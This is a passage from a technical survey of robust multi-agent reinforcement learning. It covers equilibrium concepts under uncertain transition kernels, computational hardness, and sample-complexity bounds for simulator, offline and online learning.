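| **Player 1 plays Y** | 0.2, 0.7 | 2p, 1 − p |

If both play Y, the total is 1 + p, so nature picks p = 0.2. The payoffs are then 0.4 and 0.8, and neither player gains by switching. But player 2's own worst case is p = 0.4, where Y gives 0.6 and switching to X gives 0.7. The profile is therefore neither an every-kernel equilibrium nor a worst-case equilibrium. Both playing X satisfies both definitions, because p does not affect the comparison.

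He and Parker select an every-kernel equilibrium that passes the test and has the highest worst-case total payoff. They calculate each player's payoff under the kernel that minimises this total. That payoff is not a guaranteed minimum for the player, because another kernel may give the player less without lowering the total.

### Which equilibria exist

Every robust Markov game with a finite horizon, finitely many states and actions, and the (s, a)-rectangular sets of the previous section has a worst-case equilibrium. We can construct one by working backwards from the last step. Once the continuation values are fixed, each player's robust payoff for a joint action is the immediate reward plus the worst-case backup. These payoffs form an ordinary matrix game, which has an equilibrium by Nash's theorem. The players' values in that equilibrium become the continuation values for the step before.

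McMahan and colleagues extend the result to s-rectangular sets, where the adversary commits to the rows of a state before seeing the joint action. A player's worst-case payoff is no longer an average over joint actions, because the adversary's best choice depends on how the players mix. But the payoff is still a minimum of linear functions of the player's own probabilities, so it is concave, which is enough to apply Kakutani's fixed-point theorem. Their theorem also covers uncertain rewards, including reward sets that vary with the policy, provided boundedness, convexity and continuity conditions hold. Games judged by their long-run average reward need a separate argument.

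An every-kernel equilibrium may not exist. In He and Parker's counterexample, only player 2's choice affects the transitions. One of her actions reaches her goal with probability p and the other with probability q, and either probability can be the larger, depending on the kernel. Whatever mixture she plays, one of the pure actions does better under some kernel. In a companion example, an exact equilibrium exists because each player has one action that is best whatever the unknown probability is. An equilibrium of the nominal game can also remain an equilibrium under small changes to the kernel if every deviation from it loses by a large enough margin.

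An approximate every-kernel equilibrium always exists if ε is large enough, and the error bound from the previous section gives a rough idea of how large. If every kernel in U is within L1 distance α of the nominal one in each row, switching from the nominal kernel to another in U changes any player's value by at most ½ · R · H² · α, where R is the largest reward per step. At a Nash equilibrium of the nominal game, no player gains by deviating under the nominal kernel. Switching kernels can raise the deviation's value and lower the equilibrium's value, each by at most this amount, so the nominal equilibrium is an every-kernel equilibrium with ε = R · H² · α. With R = 1, H = 10 and α = 0.001, ε is 0.1.

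Correlated equilibria also have robust versions. In a robust coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE), no player can raise its robust value by ignoring the mediator. In a robust correlated equilibrium, no player can raise it with any rule for replacing recommended actions. Shi and colleagues point out that with (s, a)-rectangular sets, both reduce at each state to the ordinary notions in the matrix game of robust payoffs. Every worst-case Nash equilibrium is therefore a robust correlated equilibrium, and every robust correlated equilibrium is a robust CCE, so all three exist. A linear program still finds the two correlated kinds.

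When computing the gap for a CCE, Wang counts negative differences as zero, because a player who ignores the mediator loses the information in the recommendations and may do worse. In the game of chicken from the first section, suppose a mediator tosses a fair coin to decide which driver swerves. Each driver earns 4.5 on average by obeying and at most 4 by ignoring the mediator. The difference is −0.5, so the gap is zero.

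Even with correlated strategies, an exact every-kernel equilibrium may not exist. In the one-player gamble, a mediator can only randomise between A and B, so the smallest ε is still 0.0375. He and Parker leave robust correlated equilibria for future work.

### How a zero-sum game becomes a general one

As the previous section's example showed, separate adversaries can stop a game from being zero-sum. Suppose player 1's payoff is V, player 2's is −V, and both consider the same set of kernels. Their worst-case payoffs then add up to min V − max V, which is minus the range of V over that set. If the range were the same for all policies, the game would be constant-sum and the players' incentives would stay opposed. When the range differs between policies, the players share an interest in avoiding the joint actions they are most uncertain about.

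McMahan and colleagues show that a zero-sum game with uncertain rewards can imitate *any* two-player game. The table uses Chicken as an example, giving Row's nominal reward in a zero-sum game and the margin by which it might be wrong. Column's nominal reward is the negative of Row's, with the same margin.

| | Column swerves | Column goes straight |
|---|---|---|
| **Row swerves** | 0 ± 1 | −2.5 ± 2.5 |
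| **Row goes straight** | 2.5 ± 2.5 | 0 ± 7 |

Without the margins, going straight is better for each driver whatever the other does, so both go straight and earn 0. With the margins, each driver subtracts the margin from its own reward. The worst-case payoffs, Row's first, are (−1, −1) if both swerve, (−5, 0) if only Row swerves, (0, −5) if only Column swerves, and (−7, −7) if neither does. These are the payoffs of chicken with 7 subtracted from each, which does not affect anyone's choices, so the robust game has the same three Nash equilibria as chicken. Both drivers going straight for certain is no longer an equilibrium.

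The same construction works for any two-player game with payoffs u_1(**a**) and u_2(**a**). First, we subtract a constant from each player's payoffs so that u_1 + u_2 is at most zero for every joint action. Then we set player 1's nominal reward to (u_1 − u_2)/2 and both margins to −(u_1 + u_2)/2. Player 1's worst-case reward is then u_1, and player 2's is u_2.

A fast method for robust zero-sum games would therefore also find Nash equilibria in all two-player games, a PPAD-complete problem. McMahan and colleagues conclude that computing a worst-case Nash equilibrium is PPAD-hard even in a nominally zero-sum game with two players, one state, one step, and errors that vary independently between joint actions. They prove the same for two states and two steps when the rewards are known and only the transitions are uncertain. Uncertainty about the next state then takes the place of uncertainty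 about the reward.

The hardness depends on margins that differ between joint actions. If every cell had the same margin, both players' payoffs would drop by a constant and linear programming would work as usual. The same holds for total variation (TV) balls if every row gives at least probability ρ_i to player i's best next state, because the adversary then lowers each backup by the same amount, ρ_i times the spread of the continuation values. In a large game, though, most joint actions lead to only a few states, and many rows give the best state no probability.

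He and Parker's single adversary also keeps zero-sum games tractable, but it protects only one side. In the table above, a nature player who sides with Column gives Row the payoffs −1, −5, 0 and −7, and Column tries to minimize Row's payoff. Row does best by swerving, which guarantees at least −5. Column gets no corresponding guarantee against errors in its own rewards.

### Penalties in place of adversaries

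McMahan and colleagues also describe robust games without mentioning adversaries. For uncertain rewards in a matrix game, player i's worst-case payoff equals

nominal payoff under π − Ω_i(π),

where Ω_i(π) is the most that errors in the set can cost player i when everyone follows π. A game in which players subtract a penalty like this from their payoffs is a *regularised* game. The worst-case equilibria of the robust game are exactly the Nash equilibria of the regularised one. In a Markov game, the same equivalence holds state by state. With uncertain transitions, the penalty also depends on the continuation values. In the running example of the previous section, a TV ball of radius 0.1 lowered the average from 6.8 to 5.8, which is a penalty of 1.

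Reinforcement-learning researchers already use such penalties to make training more stable, so the equivalence shows what kind of robustness some of them provide. Suppose the adversary can distort a player's whole payoff matrix, and the distortion's size is limited to α in the matrix norm based on Euclidean length. The penalty is then α · ‖π_i‖ · ‖π_{−i}‖, where ‖π_i‖ is the square root of the sum of player i's squared action probabilities. A pure action has length 1, while an even mix of two actions has length 0.71. Randomising therefore reduces the damage, because the adversary can no longer concentrate its distortion on one action. When each cell has its own independent margin, as in the table above, the penalty is the average margin, and randomising has no such benefit.

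The equivalence is less convincing for entropy regularisation, a widely used bonus for randomising. McMahan and colleagues match it with a set of reward errors that depends on the player's policy, so the set does not represent a fixed range of modelling mistakes. The set also appears to have the wrong sign, because it allows the reward of an action played with probability π to fall by τ ln(1/π), where τ is the strength of the bonus. With two equally good actions, planning for that worst case favours always playing one of them, while the entropy bonus favours an even mix.

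Rewriting a robust game as a regularised one doesn't make it easier to solve, since the regularised game may be just as hard. It does help to locate the difficulty. In the hard examples, the penalty contains products of the two players' probabilities, and those products can encode an arbitrary second game. McMahan and colleagues call a zero-sum game *efficiently player-decomposable* if each player's penalty splits into a convex part that depends only on its own policy and another that depends only on the opponent's, and both parts are easy to compute. A player cannot influence the opponent's part, so it drops out of the comparison between policies. What remains is

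nominal payoff to player 1 − Ω_1(π_1) + Ω_2(π_2),

which player 1 tries to raise and player 2 to lower. This is a zero-sum game again, and they show that one can solve it in polynomial time, working back from the last step in a Markov game.

For example, suppose the errors in a player's rewards against any one opponent action add up to at most α in absolute value. The adversary does the most harm by putting all of α on the player's most likely action, whatever the opponent does. The penalty is then α times that action's probability, which does not depend on the opponent's policy.

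In the tractable cases that McMahan and colleagues identify, two players have opposed interests in the nominal game and the rewards are uncertain. Most learning papers study uncertain transitions and general payoffs, where computing a worst-case Nash equilibrium remains PPAD-hard. Wang cites this hardness as a reason to learn a robust CCE instead.

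## Learning with many players

A learner with a simulator can estimate a game row by row, but the number of rows grows exponentially with the number of players. *V-Learning* (Jin, Liu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of ten players with ten actions each, who have ten billion joint actions in every state.

DR-NVI, the algorithm of Shi, Mazumdar and colleagues, samples every row, so its bound of S · H³ · D · ∏A_i / ε² (up to constants and logarithms) contains the number of joint actions, ∏A_i. With horizon 10, radius 0.2 (so D = 5), ε = 0.5 and four actions per player, the bound is 320,000 samples per state for two players and about 21 billion for ten. The accompanying lower bound contains only A_max, the largest number of actions available to any one player, which left open whether a better algorithm could avoid the product.

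### How ordinary games avoid the product

An equilibrium depends on what each player could gain by deviating, and a learner can estimate that without knowing every row. Suppose the players repeat a matrix game T times. In each round, every player draws an action from its own mixed strategy, sees only the payoff it received, and adjusts the strategy. A player's *regret* is how much more it would have earned in total by playing the best single action in every round, with the other players' actions unchanged.

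Let μ be the average of the T joint strategies. Player i's average regret against a fixed action b is

u_i(b, μ_{−i}) − u_i(μ).

This is also what player i would gain by always playing b instead of following a mediator who draws from μ. So if no player's average regret exceeds ε, μ is a coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) up to ε. Bandit algorithms, which learn only from the payoffs of the actions they try, bring player i's average regret down to ε in roughly A_i/ε² rounds. The other players affect player i only by changing its payoffs, so adding more of them does not give player i more to learn.

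V-learning extends this idea to Markov games. For each state and step, each player runs a separate bandit algorithm and stores a single value instead of one for each joint action. After a move, the player adds its reward to the stored value of the next state, then uses the sum to update the current state's value and as feedback for the bandit algorithm. Jin and colleagues prove that about S · A_max · H⁵ / ε² complete plays of the game are enough for a CCE. A correlated equilibrium takes A_max times as many. *On Improving Model-Free Algorithms for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2021) proves the same rates for a variant that updates in stages. Its players observe only the state and their own actions and rewards, and never communicate.

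For learners with a simulator, Wang quotes a bound of S · H⁴ · ΣA_i / ε² samples for Q-FTRL, an algorithm by Gen Li and colleagues. The bound depends on ΣA_i, the sum of the players' action counts, rather than their product. For ten players with ten actions each, the sum is 100 and the product is ten billion.

### Why one next state is not enough

All these methods rely on a property of ordinary averages. If the next state s′ is drawn from row p, its continuation value u(s′) averages Σ p(s′)u(s′), whatever p is. So u(s′) is still a correct estimate on average when the other players' random actions determine the row, and its errors cancel over many rounds.

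The worst-case backup is not linear in the row, so this no longer works. In Wang's two-state example from the second section, the two rows that each lead to one state with certainty have backups of 0 and 1/2. These average 1/4, but the backup of the averaged row is 0.

No formula f(s′) that uses one sampled next state can give the correct backup on average for every row. To be correct for the row that always leads to the first state, f must be 0 at that state, and to be correct for the row that always leads to the second, f must be 1/2 there. When both states are equally likely, f then averages 1/4, but the correct backup is 0.

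One way to reduce the error is to draw a batch of n next states and compute the backup of their empirical distribution. For the even row in this example, the average error is 0.25 with one draw, 0.094 with four and about 0.02 with a hundred. Wang shows that the average error is never negative, so small batches make an action look safer than it is. More rounds with the same batch size don't remove the error.

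### Averaging over the other players first

Shi, Gai and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, avoid part of the problem by changing the uncertainty set. For each of player i's own actions, they average the nominal rows over the other players' actions under the current policy, then put a total variation (TV) ball of radius ρ_i around the average. Each player now has one of these balls, which they call *fictitious* uncertainty sets, for each state and own action. The balls move whenever the other players change their policies.

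The motive for fictitious sets comes from behavioural economics. In experiments on games, people reportedly tend to work out the overall prospects of each of their own actions and then allow for risk. The standard sets reverse this order by applying the worst case to every joint action and then averaging. This is a reason to use fictitious sets when modelling human players, but it is not evidence that a simulator's errors take this form.

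For a fixed policy in which the players randomise independently, a fictitious set still gives a valid payoff floor. If the real kernel is within ρ_i of the nominal one in every row, its average over the other players' actions is also within ρ_i of the averaged row. But the floor can be lower than necessary, since the adversary can now use the whole budget on the outcomes that matter. In the two-state example, the floor falls from 1/4 to 0.

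The change can also affect what a player should do. Suppose the other player tosses a fair coin, and player 1 chooses between two actions:

- With action A, the coin decides whether the next state is worth 0 or 1.
- Action B pays 0.2 immediately and leads to the state worth 0.

With a radius of 1/2, A is worth 0.25 and B is worth 0.2 under the standard set, so player 1 chooses A. Under the fictitious set, A is worth 0 and B is still worth 0.2, so player 1 chooses B. An equilibrium for fictitious sets therefore may not be an equilibrium for the standard sets.

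Robust values in this model are not linear in the joint policy either, so Shi, Gai and colleagues also redefine the CCE. Their version is a probability distribution over joint policies in which the players act independently. A player's payoff is its average robust value over this distribution, so the adversary may respond to the drawn policy. As printed, the definition also lets a deviating player respond to each drawn policy, which would require every policy in the distribution to be a Nash equilibrium. Their comparison with ordinary CCEs makes sense only if the player chooses one deviation before the draw.

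Their algorithm, Robust-Q-FTRL, works back from the last step and repeats the following K times at each step:

1. For every player, state and own action, draw the other players' actions from their current policies and sample a next state. Do this N times.
2. Compute the worst-case backup of the N samples with the capping formula from the second section.
3. Blend the result into a running estimate of the action's value.
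4. Give each action a new probability proportional to the exponential of its scaled estimate.

After K repetitions, the algorithm averages the values, adds a bonus for statistical uncertainty, and moves back one step. It outputs a weighted collection of all the policies it has used.

The averaged row accounts for the other players' randomness, but the backup is still nonlinear in that row, so the algorithm needs N samples where Q-FTRL needs one. The theorem takes N of order H²D/ε² and K of order H³/ε². Multiplying NK by the number of steps, states and individual actions gives a total sample count of order S · H⁶ · D · ΣA_i / ε⁴. Shi, Gai and colleagues note that this bound is not directly comparable with earlier ones because it is for a different game.

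*Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (Gai and Shi, 2026) extends fictitious sets to games with too many states to list. It assumes that the averaged nominal rows and rewards are linear in d known features of each state and a player's own action. The other kernels in the uncertainty set need not have this form. The simulator bound is H⁹d³/ε⁴, which contains neither the number of states nor the number of joint actions. But if the states have no useful structure, d is S · A_max, and the bound grows with the cube of the number of states.

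### Contamination sets and a linear backup

Jiao and Li (2024), in *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning*, keep a separate set for each joint action but replace the TV ball with a contamination set. As the second section showed, its backup is (1 − θ) times the nominal average plus θ times the lowest continuation value. This backup is linear in the row, so one sampled next state gives an unbiased estimate, (1 − θ)u(s′) + θ · min u. In the two-state example with θ = 1/2, the backups of the two certain rows are again 0 and 1/2, and the backup of the averaged row is now 1/4, the average of the two.

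Q-FTRL then needs little modification and no batches. The bound is S · H³ · D · ΣA_i / ε², where D = min{H, 1/θ}. Jiao and Li also prove a lower bound with A_max in place of ΣA_i, so for a fixed number of players their algorithm is optimal up to constants and logarithms. The result holds for every θ below 1 and every ε up to H.

In the linear formula, the term θ · min u is the same for every joint action, so it never affects a choice. The players therefore behave as they would in an ordinary game in which they discount future rewards by a factor of 1 − θ per step. With θ = 0.2 and ten steps, a reward at the last step counts for 13% of its value at the first. Planning against contamination doesn't make players prefer joint actions whose outcomes are harder to disrupt.

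Contamination sets also exclude some plausible errors. Suppose the simulator assigns probability 0.05 to an outcome that never happens in reality. A TV ball of radius 0.05 is large enough to cover this error, but every distribution in a contamination set gives the outcome probability at least (1 − θ) × 0.05, so the set would need θ = 1 to cover it.

If two players have exactly opposed rewards and use the same θ, their interests remain opposed in the discounted game. Jiao and Li can therefore learn a robust Nash equilibrium in this special case with the same number of samples.

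### Decentralised learning under small radii

Ma, Chen and colleagues had earlier adapted V-learning itself in *Decentralized Robust V-learning for Solving Markov Games with Model Uncertainty* (2023). Each player still keeps one value per state and step and runs its own bandit algorithms, but the update replaces the value of the observed next state with an estimate of the worst-case backup. The target is a robust correlated equilibrium.

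Their bound on the equilibrium gap contains a term 5 · Δ · S · H², where the diameter Δ measures how far a single transition probability can vary within the uncertainty sets. More data does not reduce this term. With ten states, ten steps and Δ = 0.01, the term equals 50 in a game where a player can earn at most 10. Ma and colleagues reach accuracy ε in about S · A_max² · H⁵ / ε² plays of the game if Δ is at most ε/(SH²). In this example, with ε = 0.5, Δ could be at most 0.0005.

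A radius this small barely changes the players' values. If no probability changes by more than ε/(SH²), each row changes by at most ε/H² in L1 distance. By He and Parker's error bound from the second section, no player's value changes by more than ε/2. An exact correlated equilibrium of the nominal game is therefore robust to within ε/2, so ordinary V-learning on the nominal game would be enough.

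A second theorem allows Δ up to p_min/H, where p_min is the smallest probability of visiting any state at any step during learning. These probabilities sum to one over the states, so p_min is at most 1/S, and Δ must stay below 0.01 in the same example. The number of plays also grows by a factor of 1/p_min², which is at least 100 here. The printed definition of Δ is even stricter because it compares rows for different joint actions. Read literally, it requires that the players' choices barely affect the next state, although the paper's formula for contamination sets does not include such comparisons.

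Both theorems assume an estimator that is accurate for every state and joint action. For Kullback–Leibler balls, Ma and colleagues suggest computing it from the known centre of the ball. A learner that doesn't know the centre would have to estimate it for each joint action, which brings back the original problem. The output policy is also awkward to use because it makes the players' behaviour depend on the history of play. At each step it picks an earlier episode that visited the current state and copies the strategy used there, and this choice limits which episodes it can pick later.

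### One batch for all players

Wang keeps the standard TV ball around every joint action, allows any radius, and still removes the product from the bound. The method works back from the last step. At each state it fixes the continuation values v_i from the step after, which leaves a matrix game with payoffs r_i(s, **a**) + T_{ρ_i}(P⁰(· | s, **a**), v_i). The players learn a CCE of this game over T rounds:

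1. Each player draws an action from its current mixed strategy.
2. The learner queries the simulator n times for the resulting joint action, and for no other.
3. Every player computes the worst-case backup of this batch, using its own radius and continuation values, and adds its known reward.
4. Each player converts the result into a loss ℓ between 0 and 1, and multiplies the weight of the action it played by exp(−γℓ/(x + γ)). Here x is the probability with which it played the action, and γ is a small constant.

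Dividing by x compensates for players trying unlikely actions less often, and adding γ prevents extreme updates when x is tiny. This rule is called EXP3-IX. After T rounds, the mediator's scheme for that state is to pick one of the rounds at random, keep the choice secret, and draw each player's action from its strategy in that round. Each player's average observed payoff becomes its continuation value for the previous step.

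The batch has to make the error of the estimated backup small without requiring an accurate estimate of the whole row. Wang rewrites the TV backup as

T_ρ(p, u) = min u + ∫ max{ p(u − min u > τ) − ρ, 0 } dτ,

where τ runs from 0 to span(u), the difference between the largest and smallest continuation values. The adversary reduces the probability of ending up more than τ above the minimum by ρ, or to zero if it is already smaller than ρ. In the running example of the second section, with values (10, 6, 0), probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and ρ = 0.1, this probability is 0.8 for τ below 6 and 0.5 from there to 10. The integral is 0.7 × 6 + 0.4 × 4 = 5.8, as before.

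For any one τ, the batch estimates a single probability, and the average size of the error is at most 1/(2√n). Subtracting ρ and cutting off at zero cannot increase it. Integrating over τ gives

| E[T_ρ(p̂, u)] − T_ρ(p, u) | ≤ span(u) / (2√n),

where p̂ is the empirical distribution of the batch. The number of states does not appear, whereas the error in estimating a whole row grows with it. The bound also holds for every row, including those the learner never queries, so it needs no separate check for each joint action.

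The players share one batch, and each sees only the payoff of the joint action they played. To show that this is enough, Wang supposes that the simulator had drawn a batch for every joint action before player i chose. These batches and the other players' actions determine what each of player i's actions would have earned, and player i's random choice is independent of them. The usual regret analysis then applies to each player, although the algorithm draws only one batch per round.

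Errors add up over the steps, so each local game must be accurate to about ε/(2H). This takes a number of rounds of order A_max · H²D²/ε² and batches of order H²D²/ε². Multiplying these by the number of states and steps gives

S · A_max · H⁵ · D⁴ / ε⁴,

up to constants and logarithms. The number of players enters only through a logarithm. With all radii at zero, the backup is linear, a batch of one is enough, and the bound drops to S · A_max · H⁵ / ε².

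The fourth power of 1/ε thus comes from the batches. Wang shows that the error of the batch estimate can shrink as slowly as 1/√n, so a better rate would need a different estimator or a finer analysis. Unbiased estimators exist for some single-agent robust problems, but they use a random number of samples, and in one early version the expected number was infinite. Wang leaves open whether similar error bounds hold for Kullback–Leibler and chi-square balls, and whether the method can work without a simulator.

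### Where the bounds cross

The table compares the bounds, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The last column gives the number of samples per state for nine players with four actions each, horizon 10, ε = 0.5, and a radius or contamination level of 0.2.

| Method | Uncertainty set | Equilibrium | Bound | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR-NVI | TV ball for each joint action | Nash, correlated or CCE | S H³ D ∏A_i / ε² | 5.2 billion |
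| Shi, Gai and colleagues | TV ball around averaged rows | CCE (redefined) | S H⁶ D ΣA_i / ε⁴ | 2.9 billion |
| Jiao and Li | Contamination | CCE | S H³ D ΣA_i / ε² | 720,000 |
| Ma and colleagues | Small sets for each joint action | Correlated | S A_max² H⁵ / ε² plays | Radius too large |
| Wang | TV ball for each joint action | CCE | S A_max H⁵ D⁴ / ε⁴ | 4.0 billion |

Only DR-NVI and Wang's method solve the same problem at this radius. Wang's bound is smaller when

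∏A_i / A_max > H²D³/ε².

The right-hand side is 100 × 125 / 0.25 = 50,000. With four actions each, the left-hand side is 16,384 for eight players and 65,536 for nine, so Wang's bound is smaller only with nine or more players. The difference then grows quickly, and with twenty players DR-NVI's bound is more than five million times larger. For a radius of 0.1, D doubles to 10, and Wang's bound is smaller only with eleven or more players.

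The omitted constants could move the crossing considerably, since a factor of 1,000 shifts it by about five players. They also make the method impractical as analysed. Wang's explicit settings for the example require about 520 trillion samples with ten states, nine players and a 5% failure probability. The theorem still establishes that the number of samples need not grow exponentially with the number of players.

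Except in Jiao and Li's two-player special case, all the methods that avoid the product reach correlated or coarse correlated equilibria rather than Nash equilibria. One reason is McMahan and colleagues' hardness result. Another is that even in ordinary Markov games, the number of samples needed to learn a Nash equilibrium can grow exponentially with the number of players. Players need a mediator or another shared source of randomness to play a correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium.

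## Learning from recorded data or from live play

Most of the methods in the previous section use a simulator. Learners that have only recorded data or live play can't choose which rows of the kernel to sample, so they may never find out what a player would gain by deviating, or what happens in states an adversary could send the game to.

### What a log has to contain

Suppose a learner has a log of past rounds of chicken but doesn't know the payoffs. To confirm that "Row goes straight, Column swerves" is an equilibrium, it needs the payoffs for three joint actions: that one, both drivers swerving (Row's deviation), and both going straight (Column's deviation). The fourth joint action doesn't matter, because both drivers would have to deviate to reach it. A log of only equilibrium play is not enough, because it lacks the payoffs from either driver's deviation.

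With ten players and ten actions each, the same check needs 1 + 10 × 9 = 91 joint actions out of ten billion. If the players randomise in equilibrium, the log must also cover the other joint actions this can produce.

Researchers call this condition unilateral coverage. In a Markov game, a deviation can lead to new states, and the log must cover those too. In a robust game, it must also cover the states where the adversary can send play. Blanchet, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Pessimism is Provably Efficient for Distributionally Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning*, measure all this with a single coefficient. Let d_h(s, **a**) be the probability that a recorded play is in state s with joint action **a** at step h, and let d_h^{π,P}(s, **a**) be the same probability when the players follow π and the kernel is P. The coefficient is

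C = max Σ_{s,**a**} d_h^{π,P}(s, **a**)² / d_h(s, **a**).

The maximum runs over all steps, all kernels in the uncertainty set, and all joint policies in which at most one player deviates from a particular robust Nash equilibrium. C is at least 1, and it is infinite if any of these policies, under any of these kernels, can reach a row that has probability zero in the log.

The adversary can make C large. Suppose only one recorded play in 1,000 is in a certain state at the second step, and the total variation (TV) radius is 0.2. The adversary can send play to that state with probability at least 0.2, so C is at least 0.2² / 0.001 = 40.

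### Double pessimism

Blanchet and colleagues guard against estimation error in P̂ and a different kernel at deployment at the same time, which they call double pessimism. Their algorithm, P²M²PO, has four steps:

1. Estimate P̂ from the log and form a confidence region, the set of kernels close enough to P̂ on the recorded rows. With high probability, the region contains P⁰.
2. For each joint policy and player, find the lowest value over every kernel P in the region and every kernel in the uncertainty set around P.
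3. Find the highest robust value that the player could reach by deviating, using the most favourable P in the region and then the worst kernel around it.
4. For each joint policy, take the largest difference between the results of steps 3 and 2 over all players. Output the policy for which this is smallest.

In the running example of the second section, the nominal average was 6.8, and the backup with radius 0.1 was 5.8. Suppose the confidence region allows the nominal row to be off by 0.05 in total variation. The two margins add up to 0.15, so the doubly pessimistic backup is 5.3. To evaluate a deviation, the learner first moves 0.05 of probability from the worst state to the best, which raises the average to 7.3. The adversary then lowers it by 1, to 6.3.

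Step 3 must be optimistic because underestimating the value of a deviation would make an unstable policy look stable. As long as the region contains P⁰, the difference in step 4 is at least the true equilibrium gap. The algorithm isn't given the equilibria in advance, but it avoids policies that the log covers badly because they tend to have large differences. If C is small, the difference for the equilibrium is small, and the difference for the policy the algorithm chooses is no larger.

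For TV balls and K recorded plays, Blanchet and colleagues bound the gap by

H² · √( C · S² · ∏A_i / K ),

up to constants and logarithms. An accuracy of ε therefore takes about C · S² · H⁴ · ∏A_i / ε² plays. For Kullback–Leibler (KL) balls, the bound on the gap has an extra factor of exp(H/λ)/ρ, where λ is an assumed lower limit on a variable in the dual formula. With λ = 1 and ten steps, the exponential alone multiplies the number of plays by about 500 million.

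These bounds apply to the number of samples, not to computing time. Step 4 searches over all joint policies. Even with unlimited data, this search would amount to finding a worst-case Nash equilibrium, which is PPAD-hard.

### Replacing the product with a sum

*Sample-Efficient Tabular Self-Play for Offline Robust Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reduces the S² in this bound to S and A_1A_2 to A_1 + A_2 for two-player zero-sum robust games. Its algorithm, RTZ-VI-LCB, first subsamples the log to reduce statistical dependence between entries. It then works back from the last step using worst-case backups, with a penalty that grows when a row has fewer samples or the continuation values vary more.

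They also measure coverage with a different coefficient, C_clip, which is the largest ratio of a row's probability when one player deviates to its probability in the log, with the first probability capped at 1/(S(A_1 + A_2)). The cap comes from a similar coefficient for ordinary games in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Offline Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2022). Because of the cap, a log doesn't have to contain a row as often as equilibrium play would visit it.

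The number of samples that suffices is of order

In the expression C_clip · S · (A_1 + A_2) · H⁴ · f / ε², f is the smallest of H and the two values of (Hρ_i − 1 + (1 − ρ_i)^H)/ρ_i² for i = 1, 2.

Li and colleagues prove lower bounds with the same dependence on C_clip, S and A_1 + A_2. The factor f is meant to account for the radii, but it always lies between H − 1 and H. The fraction equals (H − 1) + (H − 2)(1 − ρ_i) + (H − 3)(1 − ρ_i)² + …, so it is never below H − 1. The upper bound therefore grows like H⁵ at every radius. The lower bound grows like H⁴ if the smaller radius is below about 1/H, and like H³ divided by that radius otherwise.

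An extension to many players has the sum ΣA_i in its bound, but the bound can still grow with the product ∏A_i, depending on the log. If every state and joint action is equally common in the log, each row has probability 1/(S∏A_i). The capped ratio can then be as large as ∏A_i/ΣA_i, and multiplying it by ΣA_i gives ∏A_i. With many players, the bound is small only if the people who produced the log mostly played the equilibrium and deviated one at a time, which they could hardly have done without already knowing the equilibrium.

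### States that live play never reaches

A three-step game starts in state g. Both players earn 1 if the game is in g at the last step, and nothing if it is in state x. Under P⁰, a game in g stays there whatever the players do. In x, player 1 can pull a red or a blue lever. One returns the game to g and the other leaves it in x, but the learner doesn't know which. Player 1 uses a TV ball of radius 0.1.

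At the second step, state g has a robust value of 0.9, because the adversary can move 0.1 of the probability to x. State x is also worth 0.9 if player 1 pulls the working lever, and 0 otherwise. The robust value at the start is therefore 0.9 with the working lever and 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 with the other lever.

In live play the game never leaves g, so the learner sees the same data whichever lever works. If its policy is to pull red with probability q, it loses 0.09(1 − q) when red works and 0.09q when blue works. One of these losses is at least 0.045, no matter how many times the game is played. With a simulator, one query in x would show which lever works. A log of plays that started in g would be no better than live play. State x has probability zero in such a log, so C is infinite. Offline theorems avoid this problem by assuming that C is finite.

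Theorists measure live learning by *robust regret*, the sum of the equilibrium gaps of the policies used over K plays. In one of the two lever games, this regret is at least 0.045K. It measures worst-case performance rather than the rewards received during learning, so it keeps growing even though this learner earns the full reward of 1 in every play.

*Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (Zheng and Lin, 2026) constructs a pair of games in which no algorithm can guarantee regret below order ρHK. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (Farhat, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower bound of order ρK · min{H, ∏A_i}, so the unavoidable regret per play can also grow with the number of joint actions. Both results are for TV balls, which let the adversary use transitions that have probability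 zero under P⁰.

To make learning possible, Farhat and colleagues assume that each player has *failure states*. The player earns nothing in these states, and the game never leaves them under P⁰. The adversary then does the most harm by sending the game to a failure state, which the learner already knows is worth zero. If we add a failure state to the lever game, the robust value is 0.81 whichever lever player 1 would pull, so the learner no longer needs to know about x.

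Adding a failure state solves the learning problem by giving the adversary a more harmful option. Zheng and Lin argue that this loses no generality because it leaves optimal play in the nominal game unchanged. But it can change the robust game, and here it lowers the best robust value from 0.9 to 0.81. The assumption makes most sense where failure can really happen, as in their examples of patients who may die during treatment and computer games that a player can lose in any round.

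### Exploring with a bonus

Farhat and colleagues' algorithm, MORNAVI, combines pessimism about the environment with optimism about whatever it has not yet tried. Before each play, it does the following:

1. Estimate P̂ from the transitions seen so far, using equal probabilities for rows with no data.
2. Work back from the last step. For each player and joint action, compute the reward plus the worst-case backup around P̂, then add a bonus to get an upper estimate and subtract it to get a lower one.
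3. At each state, find a Nash, correlated or coarse correlated equilibrium (CCE) of the matrix game formed by the upper estimates.

It then plays the resulting policy once and records the transitions. The bonus is large for rows with few visits, which makes untested joint actions attractive. The lower estimates don't affect the choice of policy directly, but for TV balls they help set the size of the bonus.

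With failure states, the regret for TV balls is of order

√( D · H² · S · K · ∏A_i ),

up to logarithms. The average gap falls to ε after about D · H² · S · ∏A_i / ε² plays. Each play has H steps, so this matches the simulator bound for DR-NVI in the previous section. For two players with four actions each, ten steps, a radius of 0.2 and ε = 0.5, it comes to 32,000 plays per state, ignoring constants.

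The bonus as printed includes a term of order H²S/√N, where N is the number of visits to the row. Summing this term over K plays would give a regret bound of order H³S · √(SK∏A_i), well above the stated one. The stated bound seems to require a term that shrinks like 1/N.

KL balls exclude transitions that P⁰ rules out, so they need no failure states. Their regret bound is much larger:

√( H⁴ · exp(2H²) · S · K · ∏A_i / (ρ_min² · P_min) ),

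where ρ_min is the smallest radius and P_min is the smallest positive transition probability. Regret can never exceed HK, and with ten steps the bound is below that only after more than 10^88 plays. Farhat and colleagues note that one can replace the exponential with a factor of 1/P_min, and say that such factors remain manageable for moderate horizons. That can only be true of the version without the exponential.

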